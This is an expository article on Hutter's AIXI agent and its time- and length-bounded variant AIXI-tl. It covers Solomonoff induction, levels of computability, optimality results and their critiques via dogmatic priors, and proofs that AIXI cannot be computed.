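# AIXI and AIXI-tl: why the ideal agent cannot be computed and what time and length bounds change

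## Agents, environments and what it means to compute something

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment, assuming only that some computer program could generate that environment. The agent considers every such environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation. AIXI-tl is a variant that a computer could run in principle, because it considers only candidate programs of length at most l and allows each of them at most time t per step.

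The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and developed it in a series of papers and then a 2005 book. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) recounts this history. A second book, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), explains the prerequisites more gently and covers the two decades of progress since the first.

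### The cycle of action and percept

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) models the agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. In cycle t, the agent outputs an action aₜ, and the environment responds with a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₜ. One tape carries the actions and another carries the percepts. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so the agent's own computation lies outside the environment. This separation is harmless in a definition but becomes a problem once the agent is a physical machine.

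The history before cycle t is the string a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. These probabilities may depend on the entire past but not on future actions.

The horizon is the number of future cycles whose rewards the agent counts, and the value of a policy is the expected total of those rewards. This expectation is the sum, over every history that could unfold within the horizon, of the history's probability multiplied by its total reward. In Hutter's chess example, each cycle is one move and the only reward is a 1 for winning a game. An agent with a horizon of one cycle has no reason to prefer any opening move to another, while an agent whose horizon is much longer than a typical game tries to win as many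 games as it can, as quickly as it can.

If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, finding the best policy is laborious but routine. The agent works backwards from the last cycle, where it picks the best action after each possible history. It then averages the resulting values over the percepts that could come just before, which gives the value of each action one cycle earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the present. The procedure always ends if the actions, percepts and horizon are finite, as Hutter assumes. Hutter also assumes that rewards lie between zero and a fixed maximum, and AIXI-tl requires that they never be negative. The problem is harder when the agent does not know the probabilities and needs a principled way to assign them.

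### Turing machines and the halting problem

Hutter takes those probabilities from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for one internal state and one symbol under the head, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. One machine in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* prints 010101… for ever when started on a blank tape. In state 1 it prints 0, moves right and goes to state 2; in state 2 it prints 1, moves right and goes to state 1.

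Most computer scientists accept that a Turing machine can compute anything a mechanical procedure can. A proof that no Turing machine can do something therefore applies to every computer, whatever its speed or memory. A Turing machine's table of rules is a finite text, so another machine can read it and imitate the first step by step. A machine that can imitate all others this way is called universal. The text it reads is a program, and the program's length is its number of bits.

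Some programs finish and others run for ever, and no program can tell in every case which will happen. Suppose there were a program H that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program halts on that input. Use H to build a program D, which takes the text of a program T and applies H to the question of whether T halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that T halts, D enters an endless loop; if H reports that T does not halt, D stops at once. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, then H has reported that it does not, and if D runs for ever, then H has reported that it halts. Either way H is wrong, so H cannot exist. (Turing's own proof concerned a closely related question, whether a machine will go on printing digits without end.)

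We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. But when a program is still running after a billion steps, no general method can determine whether it will ever halt.

### Weighing programs by their length

The theory turns program lengths into probabilities by using self-delimiting programs, in which no valid program is the beginning of another. *Ultimate Intelligence Part III* (2017) compares such a program to a computer file that ends with an end-of-file symbol, since the machine can detect from the program alone where it ends. Each program p receives the weight 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits.

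These weights add up to at most one, a result called Kraft's inequality. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, explains the weight as the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a particular 10-bit program has probability 2⁻¹⁰. Two different programs can never both come up in the same run of tosses, because one would then have to be the beginning of the other. Their probabilities therefore cannot total more than one. If the valid programs were 0, 10 and 110, for example, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 7/8. If every bit string were a valid program, the strings of each length would contribute a total of one and the sum would be infinite.

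In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed to predict data by weighing all the programs that reproduce it. Solomonoff's prior M gives a string x the probability

M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

leaving out programs that only add unread bits to a shorter one. The probability that the next bit is 0 is then M(x0)/M(x).

Suppose the string so far is 01010101 and only three programs matter (the lengths are invented). The first has 10 bits and prints 01 forever. The second has 14 bits and prints 01 four times, then prints 1s forever. The third also has 14 bits, prints 01 four times and stops. In units of 2⁻¹⁴, their weights are 16, 1 and 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/18 and 1 with probability 1/18. If it is 0, only the 10-bit program still matches the string.

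Longer programs keep some weight in the real sum, but they can cause only a limited number of bad predictions. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the whole infinite sequence, called the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. That program contributes 2^−K to M at every stage, so M of the data seen so far never falls below 2^−K. M of the data also equals the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit in turn, multiplied by a factor of at most one, so only a limited number of those probabilities can be far below one. Hutter shows that if we subtract each of them from one, square the differences and add up the squares over the whole infinite sequence, the total is at most (½ ln 2)·K. For K = 10, that is just under 3.5. Each time the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below one half, it adds more than 1/4 to the total, so this can happen at most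 thirteen times. A similar bound holds for random sequences, provided that their probabilities are computable.

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, which Neth (2022) raises as a problem in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. One machine has a shorter program for "zeros for ever" than for "ten zeros, then ones", but a sufficiently odd machine reverses the order, so the prediction after ten zeros is a one. Defenders reply that the predictions of different machines converge as data accumulates. Neth accepts this for the ideal prior but argues that computable approximations to it do not always converge. If so, the reply is of little use to anyone who has to compute a prediction.

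AIXI needs a version of M for a world that responds to actions. In this version, the programs read the agent's actions and print percepts, and the weighted sum over environments is the universal mixture, written ξ.

### Probabilities that fall short of one

In the example with three programs, the two possible next bits had probabilities of 16/18 and 1/18. The remaining 1/18 belongs to the program that stops. A probability assignment of this kind is a semimeasure. For every string x it satisfies

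ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1),

where an ordinary probability measure would have an equals sign. The gap appears wherever a program stops, or goes on running without printing anything more. Discarding such programs in advance would solve the problem, but that would require knowing which programs go on printing for ever. As Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures.

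On the usual reading, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) spells out, the missing probability at x is the probability that the sequence ends exactly there. For an agent, this amounts to a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter give a small environment in which this chance matters. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is an even chance that the interaction ends and no percept arrives. A reward in cycle t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. The cautious policy of always choosing action 1 is better, with a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, because the chance of still receiving percepts also halves in every cycle.

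Wyeth and Hutter question whether a gap in the predictions usually corresponds to a real chance of death. It may only mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance and could belong to any continuation. For ordinary sums of non-negative rewards, the choice between these interpretations doesn't matter, because Wyeth and Hutter prove that a method of averaging designed for ignorance gives the standard value. The choice matters for agents with other goals, which have to assign some value to a history that breaks off.

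A common repair is to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to one. In the example, they become 16/17 and 1/17. However, the rescaled predictions are harder to compute.

### The levels of computability

Some uncomputable problems are much harder than others. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe the levels of uncomputability that matter for AIXI in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

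A function is computable if some machine halts with its exact value for every input. Addition of whole numbers is an example.

No machine can print all the digits of a number such as π and halt, because there are infinitely many. But a program can take any positive whole number k and return a fraction within 1/k of π. A function is called estimable if a program can approximate its values to any chosen precision in this way. For practical purposes, estimable functions are as good as computable, because the user knows how large the error can be.

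Solomonoff's prior M is one level harder. It is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate it from below with estimates that never decrease. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe how to do this by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−ℓ(p) to the estimate of M(x) whenever a program p finishes printing x. The estimate approaches the true value, but no one knows at any point how much the programs that have not yet printed x will add.

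A variant of their argument shows that no method can supply the missing error bound. Suppose a program could approximate M to any chosen precision. At every step, at least one of the two possible next bits has a probability of at most 1/2 under M, so a good enough estimate would let the program find a bit whose probability is at most 0.6. If the program prints that bit and repeats, then after n bits M of the output is at most 0.6ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. But the program has some fixed length K, so M of its output can never fall below 2^−K, which contradicts the assumption that M can be approximated this way.

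Prediction requires the ratio M(x0)/M(x), which is harder still to compute. The numerator and denominator both rise as more programs finish, so the ratio can move either way. In the example above, suppose that the program that stops is the first to print 01010101. The estimated probability of a 0 is then zero. It jumps to 16/17 when the 10-bit program catches up, and falls to 16/18 when the last one does. The ratio is limit-computable: some program's estimates converge to it, though nobody can tell how close they are at any time. Rescaling the predictions to add up to one makes M itself only limit-computable too. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any point for a provisional answer. Limit-computability is the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach. Anything beyond it requires a halting oracle, a hypothetical device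 that answers questions about which programs halt.

One example beyond that level is the prior obtained by removing from M every program that eventually stops printing. A program stays in the sum only if it prints for ever, and a long silence doesn't reveal whether it will print again. A running estimate may therefore have to change after every pause, without ever settling. Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines this prior is not limit-computable, which is a good reason to accept semimeasures. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that unrestricted AIXI is not limit-computable either.

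## AIXI: the definition and a worked example

An agent that knows its environment's probabilities can find the best policy by working backwards from the last cycle. AIXI does the same calculation with the universal mixture ξ in place of the unknown probabilities.

### The equation from the inside outwards

In cycle t, if m is the last cycle whose reward counts, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

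where

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = sum of 2^−ℓ(q) over all programs q that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ.

The round brackets after each max and Σ show the action or percept it ranges over. "Arg max" stands for the action that achieves the maximum, not the maximum itself.

The innermost sum is over programs q, each of which is a possible environment that reads actions and prints percepts. The action and percept strings both begin with the history, so a program contributes to the sum only if it reproduces the past percepts and then prints the future percepts eₜ…eₘ being considered. The sum is therefore the total weight of the environments that agree with both the past and that imagined future. Each program is deterministic, but the mixture also covers random environments, because many programs that differ only in their built-in "coin tosses" together behave like one random environment.

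The weights in the equation do not add up to one. Dividing them by the total weight of the history would turn them into probabilities, but as Hutter points out, this would divide every action's score by the same number, so the agent would still choose the same action.

The square bracket holds the total reward in the imagined future. Multiplying this total by the weight and summing over percepts gives an expected reward.

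The outer operations, read from right to left, are the backward calculation. Each Σ averages over a percept, and each max picks the best action to take before that percept. This alternation of averages and maxima is called the expectimax algorithm. The order matters because the agent chooses aₜ₊₁ after seeing eₜ. If all the maxima came before all the sums, the equation would describe an agent that commits to a fixed list of actions in advance.

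### Why AIXI explores

Suppose only two environments, E1 and E2, fit the history. E1 has a 3-bit program and E2 a 5-bit program (both lengths are made up), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. Action A gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. Action B gives 0 in E1 and 1 in E2. The agent observes only its reward.

With a horizon of one cycle, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.2, so AIXI takes A.

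With a horizon of two cycles, taking A first earns 0.5 and reveals nothing about the environment, since both environments give the same reward for A. The best second action is A again, for a total of 1.0. Taking B first reveals the environment. With probability 0.2 the reward is 1, so the environment must be E2 and a second B earns another 1. With probability 0.8 the reward is 0, so the environment must be E1 and the agent switches to A for 0.5. The expected total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so AIXI still takes A first.

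A longer horizon gives the agent more time to use what it learns. Over h cycles, starting with B is worth 0.2h + 0.8 × 0.5 × (h − 1), while taking A throughout is worth 0.5h. At a horizon of four, both are worth 2.0 and AIXI is indifferent. At a horizon of five, starting with B is worth 2.6 and taking A throughout is worth 2.5, so AIXI tries B first.

B becomes worthwhile only because the agent can respond to the result, since the equation has no separate term for curiosity. An agent that had to fix all five actions in advance would expect 0.5 from every A and 0.2 from every B, so it would not choose B at any horizon.

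By the same arithmetic, if E2's program is d bits longer than E1's, AIXI tries B first only when its horizon exceeds 2^d cycles. The threshold is four cycles for the two extra bits in the example and would be 1,024 for ten. A modest change in program length can therefore decide whether AIXI ever tries an action, and switching to a different universal machine can cause such a change.

Hutter gives an example in which an unlimited horizon fails. Suppose an agent may take l days of paid holiday after √l consecutive days of unpaid work. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work first, so an agent with an unlimited horizon keeps postponing its holiday and never earns anything. Hutter considers the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. A common alternative to a sharp cut-off is discounting,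 which gives later rewards smaller weights whose sum is finite. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, dividing by that sum keeps the value of every policy in the same range.

### What AIXI learns

The universal mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. If an environment μ has weight w in the mixture, then

ξ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ) ≥ w · μ(e₁…eₙ | a₁…aₙ)

for all actions and percepts. This property is called dominance, and it limits how wrong AIXI's predictions can be. Suppose that the true environment is E2 and that the agent takes B in every cycle. AIXI gives the first reward of 1 a probability of 0.2. That reward rules out E1, so AIXI predicts every later reward with certainty. The product of all these probabilities is 0.2, exactly the lowest value that dominance permits. If AIXI had given any later reward a probability below one, the product would have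 fallen below the limit.

Hutter proves the general result by the same reasoning as for Solomonoff's predictor. If the true environment is computable, the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the true probabilities sum to a finite number over an infinite history. The predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities, whatever rule selects the actions.

This convergence holds only on the history that the agent follows. Suppose again that the true environment is E2, but AIXI has a horizon of three cycles, counted from the current cycle. It always takes A, expects 0.5 and receives 0.5. Its predictions are correct, but the weights remain at 0.8 and 0.2, and it never learns that B would give twice the reward. More generally, Leike and Hutter (2015) state in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges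 to the true value, but its estimates for actions it does not take need not.

### The claims of optimality

AIXI has the highest value under ξ by definition. Hutter wanted to show that it is also universally optimal, meaning that no program can learn or solve tasks significantly faster, counted in cycles of interaction. The theory's central claim is that we should expect this of AIXI, but the claim was a conjecture, and two of Hutter's own examples show why it is hard even to state precisely.

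In the first environment, the agent's opening action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every cycle, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 in every cycle. A second environment swaps the two actions. Whichever action an agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments. Therefore, no agent can do as well in every environment as an agent that knows from the start which environment it is in.

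In the second example, only one of N possible actions ever earns a reward. An agent can find it only by trying actions one at a time, which may take N − 1 mistakes. If N is about a million, the right action can be specified in about 20 bits. On a sequence with a 20-bit program, Solomonoff's predictor gives the correct bit a probability below one half at most 27 times. An agent may need a million attempts because each failure rules out only one action. For agents, no error bound that depends only on the environment's complexity can be much lower than a million in this case.

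Neither example shows a flaw specific to AIXI, since every agent faces the same difficulty. Hutter therefore turned to weaker standards. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and Hutter proved that AIXI's policy has this property. A policy is self-optimising if its average reward approaches the best possible average. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in every environment of a class, then so is the policy of an agent that plans with a weighted mixture of that class. The result applies, for example, to repeated games and to bandit problems, in which each action has a fixed but unknown chance of reward. It doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, which includes heaven and hell.

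AIXI also has the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. They take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments ν of w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the weight of the environment and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. This sum equals the value of π under the universal mixture, so AIXI scores highest automatically. Even AIXI scores below 1, because some environments never pay anything. A simple lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first k cycles can come as close to AIXI's score as we like if k is large enough, because discounting leaves little reward for later. Such a table exists for every k, though no general method can compute it.

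The weights in this measure express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for these weights. Another problem, even for those who accept the principle, is that simplicity depends on the choice of universal machine.

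### Bad universal priors

Leike and Hutter showed that these optimality results say much less about AIXI than they seem to.

Every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that some policy π is not, because another policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both could reach. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives reward 1 for ever if the agent takes π's action and 0 for ever if it takes any other. In this environment π does better than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain one finite history and one action. An agent that repeats the same action for ever is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI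 is.

The other results concern the choice of universal machine. Mixing any universal mixture with any one environment in the class gives another universal mixture. One can therefore give any environment in the class a very large weight and still satisfy Hutter's definition of AIXI.

Leike and Hutter use this freedom to build what they call a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and sends the agent to hell at its first departure from π. The new mixture is

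ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number, such as 0.01. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no percept can change their relative weights of 100 to 1. If the agent departs from π, it expects hell with a probability of about 0.99. Even if the remaining possibility offers the maximum reward, the expected value of departing is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Following π is therefore the better choice whenever it has a value above 0.01 under ξ. AIXI follows π, never tests the threat, and has no occasion to find out that it is empty.

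Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior also gets only a third right, fewer than by tossing a coin. With a horizon of one cycle, AIXI would succeed, because hell afterwards cannot deter an agent that cares only about the next reward.

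A second construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Every program for the new universal machine begins with m extra bits, one for each cycle. If the bit for a cycle is 1, the machine reverses the agent's action in that cycle before passing it to the rest of the program. All strings of extra bits have equal weight, so every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the rest of the program, whatever the agent does. The agent's choices therefore make no difference to its expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties between policies.

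Legg-Hutter intelligence has the same weakness. AIXI built on one universal machine can score close to the minimum on a test that uses another. This happens if the test gives a weight of 0.99 to an environment that sends an agent to hell if its first action matches AIXI's, and to heaven otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Conversely, for every computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a universal machine on which it scores close to the maximum.

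It is hard to exclude such machines as unnatural, because it is hard to say in general what makes a machine natural. The machine behind the indifference prior does look odd, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how briefly they can simulate one another, and found that the probability distribution this approach needs does not exist. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine still leaves the problem of choosing the reference machine. Leike and Hutter also calculate that the dogmatic machine can simulate the ordinary one with a translation program of only about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is about seven bits when ε is 0.01.

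Solomonoff's predictor also depends on the choice of universal machine, but the choice does less damage. Changing the machine adds a fixed number of bits to program lengths, and so at most a fixed amount to the bound on total error. As *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes, these bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large, so they are compatible with very bad decisions. Still, a predictor sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, while an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, so a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the action that would correct its mistake.

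More exploration can correct this. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, a variant of AIXI with added exploration, approaches the best possible value on average over time in every computable environment, whichever universal machine is used. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. Its guarantee also compares the agent only with the best that is still possible in its present situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap can satisfy the guarantee while earning almost no reward.

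### AIXI as a gold standard

Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence, but add that it "may still serve as a gold standard for AI".

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets out what supporters of AIXI still claim. The report comes mainly from Google DeepMind, and Hutter and Legg are among its authors. It describes AIXI as the endpoint of a scale of intelligence on which present and future AI systems rank lower. It claims only that no other agent has a higher expected reward when the universal prior supplies the weights, not that AIXI earns the most in every environment. The negative results do not refute this claim, because it holds for any choice of machine. But this also makes the claim weak, because it holds equally for AIXI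 with a dogmatic prior.

Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI implicitly settles the trade-off between exploring and collecting rewards, as it does in the example with actions A and B. This is true relative to the prior, but a dogmatic prior can lead AIXI to never explore.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, but report the common view that it is irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. That argument works for prediction but not for action. In the example with actions A and B, if E2's program were eight bits longer, AIXI would try B only if its horizon exceeded 1,024 cycles, rather than four. As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximate version of the universal predictor on as much interesting data as possible, so that the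 data rather than an arbitrary machine shape its expectations.

One can also defend AIXI's refusal to explore. An agent that has good reason to expect disaster from an action is right to avoid it, so the fault lies in the prior, not in how AIXI uses it. Since AIXI learns from any history it goes through, an outside teacher could correct a bad prior by forcing AIXI to take the actions it avoids. In E2, a single forced B would reveal the better reward, and AIXI would choose B from then on. One forced departure from π that earned any reward would likewise refute the environment behind the dogmatic prior. But the teacher would already have to know that the forced action was safe.

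## Why no computer can run AIXI

Three separate obstacles prevent a computer from running AIXI. First, no program can compute AIXI's actions. Second, under one definition of value, no program can even produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right actions. Third, even a version of AIXI that considered only environments a computer can simulate would have to search a number of futures that grows exponentially with the horizon, and this is the only obstacle that faster hardware would reduce.

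### The sequence that defeats a predictor

The first obstacle to running AIXI is prediction. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* defines a computable predictor as a program that takes any finite string of bits and halts with a guess at the next bit. The predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

For any computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p gets wrong at every bit. The first bit is the opposite of what p guesses when given the empty string, and each later bit is the opposite of what p guesses when given all the bits before it. A program can generate this sequence by running p, which always halts, and flipping each guess. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable sequence. This is a diagonal argument, and the proof that no program solves the halting problem has the same form.

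Suppose, for example, that p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the second bit is 0. The counts are then tied again and the pattern repeats, so p guesses every bit of 101010… wrong. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but a different sequence defeats it. The program for that sequence is longer than the predictor by only a fixed number of bits, which it uses to run the predictor and flip its guesses.

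Letting the predictor p toss coins does not avoid this problem, because a program can estimate the probability that p will guess 1 and output whichever bit p is less likely to guess. Legg points out that p then does no better than a predictor that guesses completely at random.

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, in the sense that the probability it gives to the correct bit converges to one. It therefore can't be computable. If it were, a program could compute its predictions and output the opposite bit each time, producing a computable sequence that the predictor fails to learn. This diagonal argument doesn't refute the actual predictor, because no program can compute its predictions.

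Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, present a sharper version of the argument by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose a program could approximate Solomonoff's next-bit probabilities from below. Starting from any string, it could search for a continuation after which it can confirm that the next bit is 0 with probability above one half. The search would succeed, because after enough zeros in a row the predictor gives another zero a probability above one half. The program then adds that continuation and a 1 to the string, and searches again. The infinite sequence it builds is computable, but the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below one half infinitely often, which contradicts the limit on its total error. So no program can approximate the next-bit probabilities from below, although a program can do this for the probability of a whole string.

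### Why AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class

Leike and Hutter extend the diagonal argument to agents using rewards. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions. Then we could write an environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 while the agent does what the program would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some weight w in AIXI's mixture.

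When AIXI acts in μ, it follows its own policy and so receives no reward. Its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, so the estimate eventually falls below w. But μ has predicted every percept correctly, so its share of the total weight is still at least w, and in μ a single deviation brings the maximum reward forever. On a scale from 0 to 1, AIXI's estimate of the value of deviating is therefore at least w, which is higher than its estimate for its own policy. AIXI always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it would have to deviate from its own policy. This is a contradiction, so the program cannot exist. The proof works for every universal machine.

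A finite table could list all the actions of an agent with a fixed, finite lifetime. For such agents, the claim that AIXI is incomputable means that no program can take a lifetime as input and return the correct table.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. This includes the universal mixture ξ, but not an environment that reproduces AIXI's policy. In such an environment, the agent would spell out a history and the environment would reply with the action AIXI would take after it. If a program could approximate this environment's probabilities from below, its estimate for the correct reply would eventually exceed one half, while its estimate for any wrong reply would stay at zero. We could then find AIXI's action after any history by waiting for an estimate to exceed one half. Since AIXI is not computable, this environment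 is outside the class, and AIXI gives it zero weight.

This matters when the world contains a second AIXI. Some program in the class may reproduce the second agent's moves in a particular game, but nothing guarantees it. The requirement that an agent's prior give non-zero probability to what the other agents actually do is called a grain of truth. Reflective oracles offer a way round the diagonal argument by randomising their answers where a definite answer would contradict itself.

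### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical work. They rank agents by the help a machine would need to compute their actions. At level 1 the machine needs no help, so the actions are computable. At level 2 it needs a halting oracle. Level 2 is the same as limit-computability, because a machine with a halting oracle can find out whether a series of guesses will ever change again. At level 3 the machine needs an oracle for the halting of machines that have a halting oracle, and level 4 adds one more step of the same kind. These levels are Δ₁ to Δ₄ of the arithmetical hierarchy.

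An agent that knows its environment can compute a nearly best action if the environment always produces a next percept and both the percept probabilities and the discounting are computable. The agent can ignore rewards so distant that together they add less than, say, 0.001 to an action's value, and calculate the rest as precisely as it likes. This makes choosing a nearly best action a level 1 problem. Finding the exact best action is harder because two actions may tie. A precise enough calculation will reveal any difference in value, but if the values are equal, the agent can calculate forever without being sure. It can still assume a tie until it finds a difference, and because this guess changes at most once, the exact choice is at level 2.

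AIXI doesn't know its environment, which raises each problem by one level. It works with the universal mixture, so a program can only produce value estimates that converge at an unknown rate. Suppose actions A and B both have a value of exactly 0.5. Their estimates approach 0.5, but which one is higher may keep changing forever, so a program that picks the action with the higher current estimate may never settle on one. Given the value estimates, a machine at level 3 can decide whether the two limits are equal, which gives an upper bound of level 3 for exact AIXI.

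The problem is easier if we accept an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is always within ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter prove that for AIXI such a policy exists at level 2. Their proof rounds the values to a grid. A simpler way to see the result is to have the program keep its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than some margin, such as 0.01. The estimates converge, so they eventually move by much less than the margin, and from then on the program switches only to actions that really are better. There are finitely many actions, so the switching must stop, and the final choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best. Using smaller margins in later cycles keeps the total loss within ε.

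In an example from Leike and Hutter, the environment is a mixture of infinitely many worlds with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever in every world. Action α does the same in a given world only if a certain search, different for each world, eventually succeeds. So α is exactly as good as β if every search succeeds, and slightly worse if even one fails. The choice of an exact agent that prefers α in a tie would reveal whether all the searches succeed, which in general is not a level 2 question. An ε-optimal agent can take β. So can an exact agent that prefers β in a tie, so the difficulty depends on the rule for breaking ties. The example also uses a special environment rather than AIXI's universal mixture.

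Giving up exactness sacrifices little, because ε can shrink towards zero at any computable rate, so that the policy's value approaches the best possible value over time. Leike and Hutter use the same idea to construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp, the variant of AIXI with added exploration. This version follows nearly optimal policies both when it explores and when it collects rewards, and it keeps BayesExp's guarantee.

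Even an ε-optimal AIXI can be uncomputable. To show this, Leike and Hutter build an environment ν that copies the universal mixture until the observations spell out a number n. After that, action α gives a reward of 1/2 for ever. If the agent takes β instead, ν runs the nth program and sends nothing until that program halts, and then gives a reward of 1 for ever. They combine the two as

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ,

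which is itself a universal mixture, so some universal machine produces it. When the agent has to choose, ν has four fifths of the total weight. If the nth program halts, β is worth at least 0.8 and α at most 0.6. If it never halts, β is worth at most 0.2 and α at least 0.4. Any agent that stays within 1/9 of the best value must therefore take β exactly when the program halts, so its actions solve the halting problem. The agent has seen no evidence about the program. The answer is already in its prior, because the weights depend on what programs really print.

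This result holds for a specially chosen universal machine. The argument with the environment μ covers every universal machine, but it applies only to exact AIXI, because AIXI may lose as little as w in value by never deviating, and an ε-optimal agent can ignore a loss smaller than ε.

### Two claims that seem to conflict

Hutter writes that an algorithm can produce a series of outputs that converges to AIXI's exact action, though we can never be sure that it has reached it. In 2015, Leike and Hutter reported that AIXI is not limit-computable, meaning that no such algorithm exists. The two claims rest on different assumptions about the horizon, ties and the definition of value, which is why they appear to conflict.

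Hutter gives AIXI a finite horizon in each cycle, so the equation combines finitely many sums and maxima of non-negative quantities that a program can approximate from below. The program can therefore approximate each action's score from below too. If one action is strictly best, its approximate score eventually rises above the others and stays there, so Hutter's claim is correct in that case.

Hutter also leaves out the division by the total weight of the history, while Leike and Hutter include it. The division can't explain the disagreement, because it doesn't change which action is best. But it still matters, because AIXI-tl relies on values that a program can approximate from below, and with the division the scores can move both up and down.

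Ties leave a gap in Hutter's claim. He suggests breaking them with a fixed order of actions, but the algorithm may keep changing which of two equally good actions it ranks higher, and so may never converge. Leike and Hutter place exact AIXI with a finite horizon at level 3 or below, but do not prove that level 2 is too low. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could avoid the problem by storing a list of them. For AIXI as Hutter originally defined it with an infinite horizon, Leike and Hutter leave open whether any universal mixture produces only finitely many ties, or infinitely many.

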